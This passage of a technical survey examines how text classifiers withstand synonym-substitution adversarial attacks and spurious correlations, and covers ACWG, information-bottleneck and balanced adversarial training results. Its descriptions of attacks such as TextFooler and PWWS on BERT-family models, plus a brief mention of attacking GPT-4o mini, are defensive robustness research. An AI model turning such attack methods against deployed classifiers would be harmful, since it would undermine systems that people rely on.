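The number of groups also affects the lowest group accuracy. Splitting a group can never raise it, and chance variation in small groups tends to lower it. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 70% in every group and each group has 100 test texts. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 65% with four groups and about 62% with 16. This is one reason not to compare the CivilComments results for four groups with those for 16.

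Rankings may not carry over to other data either. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared worst-group accuracies across image benchmarks and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on both, so one benchmark being too easy to separate the methods does not explain the disagreement. Text benchmarks may not agree any better.

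Counterfactual test sets depend on how their editors chose to reverse a label. Joshi and He's results for sentence pairs, given earlier, show how much this can matter. Training on edits that insert words made RoBERTa more accurate on such edits but less accurate on edits that replace words. The winner therefore depends on the mix of edits in the test, as accuracies calculated from those results show:

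| Test set | Trained on unedited pairs | Trained on inserted-word edits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% insertions, 20% replacements | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| 20% insertions, 80% replacements | 75.1% | 70.1% |

If the same people edit the training and test texts, both sets will tend to have the same mix of edits, which favours the method that learned those editors' habits. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites several studies in which models failed on kinds of edits that were absent from their training data. A better test would use different editors for the test texts and report accuracy separately for each type of edit.

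### A minimum report

To compare two methods, a reader needs at least these figures for both:

| Figure | Details to give with it |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | The test texts, which should be the same for both methods |
| Worst-group accuracy | The rule that defines the groups and the size of the smallest one |
| Accuracy under a renewed attack | The search method, synonym list, limits on changes and queries, and the result after rescaling |
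| Certified accuracy, where available | The permitted substitutions, which should match those of the attack |
| Validity of the altered texts | The share that people label correctly, and the same share for unaltered texts |
| Spread over seeds | The range over several training runs, with a new attack on each |

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are most useful together. For Jia and colleagues' convolutional network, they differed by less than one point, so a better attack could lower its accuracy only slightly. If they were 20% and 75%, the classifier's actual robustness would be largely unknown.

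People need to check the altered texts separately for each method, because a stronger defence can force the attacker to change the text more. Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on attacked texts and on blends of training examples, which raised its accuracy on film reviews under the PWWS attack from 28.1% to 50.4%. The average share of words changed also rose, from 37% to 60%. If this makes more of the remaining successful attacks invalid, the measured gain understates the real one.

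Accuracy under attack can vary between random seeds by as much as the gains that papers report. Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa three times on the same film reviews without any defence, and its accuracy under a fresh PWWS attack was 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2%. Chiang and Lee note that attack papers usually report a single run because the attacks take so long.

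## Whether relying on causal words protects against synonym attacks

Many researchers think synonym attacks succeed because training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, including features an attacker can change without changing the correct label. If developers removed those features, the attacker would have nothing useful left to change.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, took this idea from research on images, where earlier studies had identified non-robust features as a source of classifiers' vulnerability. These features predict the label well, but an attacker can easily manipulate them. Zhao and colleagues made the argument causal with their example of critics' jargon, which an attacker can add to a favourable review.

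*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) describes an attack that exploits both causal and spurious words. It replaces words that support the correct label with similar words that have a weaker link to it, and it brings in unrelated words with a strong link to another label. The unrelated words would not affect a classifier that ignored spurious words, but the attacker could still weaken the evidence from causal words. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels a text positive mainly because of "entertaining" and "unbelievable", and an attacker can replace both.

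"Non-robust" and "spurious" therefore mean different things. Whether a word is causal depends on the task, while whether it is robust depends on the classifier's weights and the permitted substitutions. The invented weights from the TextFooler example give all four combinations:

| | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "wonderful" (2.0), if only "fantastic" (1.6) may replace it | "wonderful" (2.0), if "marvellous" (0) may replace it |
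| Spurious | "Spielberg" (1.2), if names must stay | "film" (0), if "flick" (−0.6) may replace it |

Removing spurious words protects the classifier against synonym swaps for "film" but not for "wonderful". It also discards "Spielberg", which this attacker cannot change.

### Three reviews under attack

The effect of removing spurious words depends on the text. We can compare an additive classifier that has new, invented weights with a causal-only version that sets the weights of spurious words to zero and keeps the rest unchanged. The attacker may replace any word except a name.

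- A positive review contains "Spielberg" (+1.0) and "wonderful" (+1.2). The worst permitted synonym for "wonderful" has a weight of −0.3.
- A negative review contains "Spielberg" (+1.0) and "dreary" (−1.3). The worst permitted synonym for "dreary" has a weight of −0.2.
- Another positive review contains "film" (+0.4) and "wonderful" (+1.2). Here the attacker has a stricter synonym list, so the worst replacement for "wonderful" has a weight of +0.3, but "movie" (−0.4) may replace "film".

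Both classifiers label all three reviews correctly before the attack. The table shows the sums before and after it.

| Review | Full classifier | Causal-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, "wonderful" and "Spielberg" | 2.2 → 0.7, stays right | 1.2 → −0.3, fails |
| Negative, "dreary" and "Spielberg" | −0.3 → 0.8, fails | −1.3 → −0.2, stays right |
| Positive, "wonderful" and "film" | 1.6 → −0.1, fails | 1.2 → 0.3, stays right |

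In the positive Spielberg review, the name is not evidence of quality, but it has no synonym, so it still favors the correct label when the attacker replaces "wonderful". In the negative review, the name favors the wrong label, and the attacker only has to weaken "dreary" for the name to outweigh it. In the review without a name, the attacker gains 0.8 by replacing "film", which is enough to change the answer.

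A simple rule covers all three. Let *C* be the sum of the causal weights after the worst permitted replacements, and *S* the same sum for the spurious words, both with signs chosen so that positive numbers favour the correct label. The full classifier stays right if *C* + *S* > 0, and the causal-only classifier stays right if *C* > 0. The three reviews have these values:

| Review | *C* | *S* |
|---|---|---|
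| Positive, "wonderful" and "Spielberg" | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Negative, "dreary" and "Spielberg" | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Positive, "wonderful" and "film" | +0.3 | −0.4 |

Removing spurious words eliminates *S*, which can help or hurt, but it does not raise *C*. To raise *C*, a developer has to give causal words and their synonyms similar weights. With the stricter synonym list, for example, the causal-only classifier would also get the positive Spielberg review right, with a sum of 0.3.

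The mix of majority and minority groups then determines the average accuracy under attack. Suppose 100 reviews mention Spielberg, and 90 resemble the positive one above while 10 resemble the negative one. Under attack, the full classifier is 90% accurate and the causal-only classifier is 10% accurate. If 90 of the next 100 reviews are negative, the two figures are reversed. A developer who measures accuracy under attack only on ordinary test data could therefore conclude that removing a spurious word made the classifier less robust, when it had mainly stopped benefiting from a correlation that may not last.

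Developers usually retrain the classifier after removing words. Retraining can increase the weights of causal words, so that replacing them does more damage, as with "terrible" in Wang and Culotta's antonym swaps.

### Training on groups of causal words

Real classifiers contain a mixture of such cases, so only experiments can show which effect is larger. Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*, trained classifiers to rely on causal words and then attacked them. Their method, ACWG, addresses a weakness of programs that change one word at a time. Replacing only "interesting" in "interesting and important film" gives "boring and important film", which has no clear label. ACWG looks for groups of words to change together:

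1. Fine-tune BERT, estimate how strongly each word in the training texts influences its predictions, and keep the top 20% as candidates.
2. In each text, replace each candidate with its antonym, or with a mask if it has none, and measure how far BERT's predicted probabilities move. Keep the two candidates with the largest effect, try adding each of the others, and continue up to groups of three words.
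3. Choose the three groups with the largest effect and make one altered text from each. Make a further version that keeps these words and randomly masks others with a probability of 50%.
4. Train BERT to classify the original text correctly, to represent it similarly to the masked version, and to represent it differently from the three altered texts. The program learns how much weight to give each altered text.

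Song and colleagues used PWWS, TextFooler and TextBugger, which can also change letters within a word. They limited each attack to one, two or three changed words, and tested four sets of reviews and four sets of online comments. They plot the results without listing accuracies. ACWG stayed more accurate than ordinary BERT in most cases, and its lead grew as the attacker changed more words. C2L, the earlier method that masks one causal word at a time, also tended to resist attacks better than BERT, but less well than ACWG.

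The same classifiers also did better on new data. For each of the eight training sets, ACWG's average accuracy over that set's own test texts and three other datasets was 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points higher than BERT's. The largest single gain, from 70.0% to 84.0%, was for a classifier trained on film-review sentences and tested on food reviews. Replacing gender words in tweets also changed slightly fewer predictions, 0.5% instead of 0.9%.

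This is some of the most direct evidence that the two kinds of robustness can improve together, but it doesn't show that one improvement caused the other. Masking many of the remaining words trains the classifier to give the same answer when parts of the text change, which could help against an attack whether or not the masked words are spurious. The selected groups also aren't purely causal. For a positive sentence, ACWG's best group was "beautiful" and "loves", but the next two groups added "and" and "something". The program selects words by their effect on BERT's predictions, so it can select a spurious word as causal if BERT relies on it.

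Because the attacks could change at most three words, stronger attacks also remain untested. Song and colleagues left out four sets of longer product reviews because they estimated that the search would take more than 24 hours on four graphics processors. In those reviews, replacing the most influential word changed BERT's answer less than 10% of the time, so an attacker would probably need to change many words.

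### Compressing the text representation

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features without listing any words. They added an information bottleneck, a layer that compresses BERT's output before the final classifier uses it. The layer reduces the output from 768 numbers to 100 for short sentences and news, or 200 for full film reviews.

Let *X* be the text, *Y* its label and *T* the compressed representation. The ideal objective is to minimise

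−I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards the layer for keeping information about the label. The second charges a price *β* for every bit of information about the text. Calculating *I*(*X*; *T*) exactly is impractical, so the training program uses an upper bound:

Loss = classification error + β · D_KL( P(T | X) ‖ Q(T) )

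For each text, the layer produces a distribution *P*(*T* | *X*) instead of a fixed list of numbers. *Q*(*T*) is a normal distribution that approximates the distribution of *T* over all texts, and *D_KL* measures how far *P*(*T* | *X*) differs from it. If *P*(*T* | *X*) were the same for every text, *T* would contain no information about which text the classifier received. A higher *β* pushes the layer towards making these distributions the same.

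The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The attacker could change at most 15% of the words.

| Texts | Classifier | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | BERT | 93.2 | 25.3 | 20.7 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | With bottleneck | 93.3 | 37.6 | 32.9 |
| News topics | BERT | 94.5 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| News topics | With bottleneck | 94.2 | 68.6 | 60.7 |
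| Full film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 91.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | With bottleneck | 91.5 | 52.2 | 38.7 |

These are large gains with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Under TextFooler, the bottleneck beat all five other defences on every dataset. Under BERT-Attack, an adversarial training method called TA-VAT did slightly better on news and full reviews. Combining the bottleneck with FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler further, to 64.3% on full film reviews. Without the 15% limit, accuracy on film-review sentences fell to 21.1% with the bottleneck and 5.6% without it. The experiments predate the rescaling check of Raina and colleagues, so stalled searches may account for part of the gain.

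BERT's 0.8% on full film reviews is surprising because Ravuru and Srivastava's edits suggest that its answers there depend mostly on the opinion expressed. A classifier may be vulnerable even without relying heavily on spurious words.

### Why compression does not separate causal from spurious words

The bottleneck's loss does not distinguish causal features from spurious ones. It rewards both for predicting the label and penalizes both for the information needed to store them. Suppose half the texts in a balanced dataset contain a spurious feature whose presence or absence identifies the correct label 90% of the time. A causal feature, also present in half the texts, identifies the label only 80% of the time because of negation and sarcasm. Storing either feature takes one bit, but the spurious feature provides 0.53 bits about the label and the causal feature provides 0.28.

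| Price *β* | Net value of spurious feature | Net value of causal feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

If the layer could keep only one feature, it would keep the spurious one under either compression penalty. Under the higher penalty, it would discard the causal feature even if there were room for both. Compression removes information that takes many bits relative to how much it helps on the training data, and a strong spurious correlation takes few bits relative to how much it helps.

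Results at different values of *β* fit this account. As *β* increased, accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too narrow a bottleneck also removes useful features. At a *β* of 10, representations of positive and negative sentences overlapped, and clean accuracy dropped significantly.

They also tested whether their classifier relied more on sentiment words than BERT did. To score each word, they set its embedding to zero, recorded how much the probability of the correct label fell, and divided this by the sum of the absolute changes for all words in the sentence. They added up the scores of the words whose human sentiment labels matched the sentence's label. On sentences altered by TextFooler, this total was 4.6% for the new classifier and −7.9% for BERT. On 200 sentences selected from these, the totals were 23.7% and −3.6%.

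This comparison largely repeats the accuracy result. BERT misclassified over 97% of the altered sentences, and when a classifier chooses the wrong label, sentiment words are unlikely to have given much support to the right one. On the 200 selected sentences, the new classifier was 92.0% accurate and BERT 7.3%, so the selection strongly favoured the new classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that the score rises with accuracy. Scores on unaltered sentences that both classifiers label correctly would be more informative, as would accuracy on minority groups.

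The bottleneck could instead have helped by making the classifier less sensitive to small changes of any kind. A replacement can affect the prediction only through this layer, which has fewer numbers, and the penalty favours representations that differ less between texts. Synonyms could then have more similar effects, which would raise *C*, even if the classifier still relies on "Spielberg".

### Testing both kinds of robustness on the same models

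In their survey, Wang and colleagues wrote that the relationship between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes in data was relatively underexplored. They cited a study of images in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no improvement on natural ones.

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, measured both on RoBERTa models trained on SNLI sentence pairs. They compared ordinary training with four alternatives:

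- adding the MNLI sentence pairs;
- adding automatically altered copies of the training pairs;
- debiasing, which uses a model of known shortcuts to discourage the main model from learning them;
- filtering, which discards the 90% of pairs that simple classifiers find easiest, since easy pairs are more likely to contain shortcuts.

They measured performance on new data with HANS and two other collections of difficult sentence pairs. To test robustness to small changes, they altered the SNLI test pairs with six fixed procedures, including synonym replacement and swapped letters. They also counted how many queries the BAE attack needed to fool each model.

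| Training | Ordinary test pairs | New datasets | Altered test pairs | BAE queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% | 53.6 |
| More sources | 87.8% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 54.4 |
| Altered copies | 87.2% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 55.1 |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 54.8 |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.8% | 64.3% | 51.1 |

Debiasing improved robustness only slightly, by 1.6 points on new datasets and 0.4 on altered pairs. Filtering gave the best result on new datasets and by far the worst on altered pairs. Filtering did reduce reliance on word overlap, since it raised accuracy from 28.2% to 46.3% on one part of HANS where word overlap is misleading.

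Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering hurts robustness, but the table doesn't show that the filtered model is unusually sensitive to small changes. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs had already fallen by 27 points, and altering the pairs didn't lower it further. The alterations lowered ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy by 10 points and debiased RoBERTa's by less than 2. The filtered model's main problem seems to be that it learned the original task poorly from a tenth of the data. Comparing it with a model trained on a random tenth would have separated the effect of the filter from that of having less data.

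The six procedures also didn't search for each model's weaknesses, so they resemble random rewording more than an attack. The number of queries needed by BAE, which does search for weaknesses, differed by less than 8% across the five models. By that measure, reducing reliance on shortcuts made little difference to robustness.

The researchers do report a positive correlation between the two kinds of robustness, but it comes from images of handwritten digits. They used between 10% and 100% of the training set, and more data improved both. Such a correlation can arise even if neither kind of robustness affects the other. The gains can also differ greatly in size. In question answering, training on more sources raised the score on new datasets by 9.8 points and the score on altered questions by 1.4.

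All these text results come from BERT-family models. Two 2026 studies tested newer language models. Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-4o mini with synonyms, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models for reliance on shortcuts, but neither study did both.

### When training against synonyms weakens causal words

A defence against synonym attacks could also change how much a classifier relies on causal words. In the experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that training BERT on random synonym swaps made it less sensitive to antonyms. They also tested RoBERTa and two other training methods. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on MNLI, so lower numbers are better. An antonym attack succeeds if the classifier keeps its answer.

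| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| On texts from the A2T attack | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER, the method with random swaps, protected best against synonym attacks, but it harmed RoBERTa's response to antonyms more than BERT's. For example, replacing "employers" with "employee" can change whether one sentence follows from another, but a classifier that has learned to ignore small changes may give the same answer.

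Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to training the classifier to treat all texts within a certain distance alike, even though an antonym can be closer to the original word than a synonym is. Their synonym sets may have made this worse, because they used a word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, an ordinary word embedding. If "bad" is among the neighbours of "good", SAFER trains the classifier to ignore the words it should rely on. A2T normally uses a counter-fitted embedding, which keeps antonyms apart, and training on A2T's texts left the antonym results almost unchanged.

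Balanced adversarial training uses both kinds of edit. For each text *x*, the program creates a version *x_f* with synonyms and a version *x_o* with an antonym. One form of the method adds this penalty to the usual loss:

α · d(x, x_f) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_o))

Here *d* is the distance between two internal representations, and *α* and *β* set the strength of each part. The penalty pulls the synonym version towards the original and pushes the antonym version away until it is at least *m* from the original. The balanced results in the table come from a variant that compares the two distances directly. This variant cut the success of antonym attacks on BERT by 23 points and raised clean accuracy from 84.0% to 84.7%, but BERT kept less than half of the protection against synonyms that SAFER had provided. Making a classifier more sensitive to causal words and less sensitive to synonyms are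 therefore separate aims, and training has to include both.

### A spurious colour that improved accuracy under attack

The clearest evidence that spurious features don't always make a classifier easier to attack comes from image research. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tinted photographs from ten categories slightly red or green. Most images in five categories were redder, and most in the other five were greener. They varied the strength of this correlation between tint and category in the training data, and attacked the classifiers on test images with the same correlation.

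A stronger correlation raised clean accuracy, as expected, because the tint helped identify the category. It also raised accuracy under attack, by up to four times as much. Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived, but they found a similar effect with natural backgrounds.

They also tested the reverse relationship, using 20 image classifiers trained against attacks, and found that this training had often increased reliance on backgrounds. Ten had trained against attackers with a limit on the overall size of the change, and ten against attackers with a limit on the change to each pixel. When the researchers replaced each background with one from a random category, nine of the first ten and five of the second ten lost more accuracy than ordinarily trained classifiers. One had a relative loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version of the same network.

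A linear model explains why. Let *θ* be the list of weights on all features and *σ*² the mean squared error without an attack. If the attacker can change the features by at most *ε*, the expected squared error under the worst attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where *c*₁ is about 0.80 and *c*₂ about 0.36. The measure ‖*θ*‖ depends on how the rules limit the attacker. Compare a model that puts a weight of 1 on a causal feature with one that puts 0.5 on the causal feature and 0.5 on a closely correlated spurious one. The table shows how far an attacker with *ε* = 1 can move each model's output.

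| Limit on the attacker | Causal feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean length of the change | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest change to any one feature | 1 | 1 |

With either of the first two limits, the attacker must split a fixed amount of change between two features, so using both protects the model. With the last, the attacker can change both features fully, so the spurious one gives no protection, though it can still help if its natural variation is much larger than *ε*, because the attacker then cannot change it enough to hide what it indicates. The theory assumes that causal and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true.

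### From images to words

Synonym substitution with no limit on the number of changed words resembles the last row of that table. The attacker can replace both "wonderful" and "film", so spreading the classifier's weight over more replaceable words provides no protection by itself. A spurious word still helps if it points to the correct label and has no harmful synonym. The name in the positive Spielberg review is an extreme example because the attacker cannot change it.

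If an attacker can change only a limited number of words, they must again choose which ones to replace. In the positive review with "wonderful" and "film", unlimited replacement lowered the full classifier's sum from 1.6 to −0.1. If the attacker can change only one word, the best choice is "wonderful", which lowers the full classifier's sum from 1.6 to 0.7 and the causal-only classifier's from 1.2 to 0.3. Both classifiers now label the review correctly, and the full classifier has the larger margin. A strict limit can therefore make a classifier that uses spurious words look more robust than it would under a stronger attack.

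The effect may not be the same size for reviews, because few reviews name a famous director, while every photograph has a background. Moayeri and colleagues also kept the colour correlation in their test images, which corresponds to testing mainly on the majority group. But on negative reviews that mention Spielberg, his name would make the attack easier.

Training against synonym attacks could still increase reliance on names, as training against image attacks increased reliance on backgrounds. This need not happen if the classifier can give "wonderful" and all its synonyms similar weights. But Jia and colleagues found chains of permitted substitutions that connect "good" to "terrible", so making synonyms more alike can also make opposites harder to tell apart. A name with no synonyms then becomes more reliable under attack than words that can be replaced. Researchers could test for this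 by measuring accuracy on unaltered negative reviews of Spielberg's films before and after such training.
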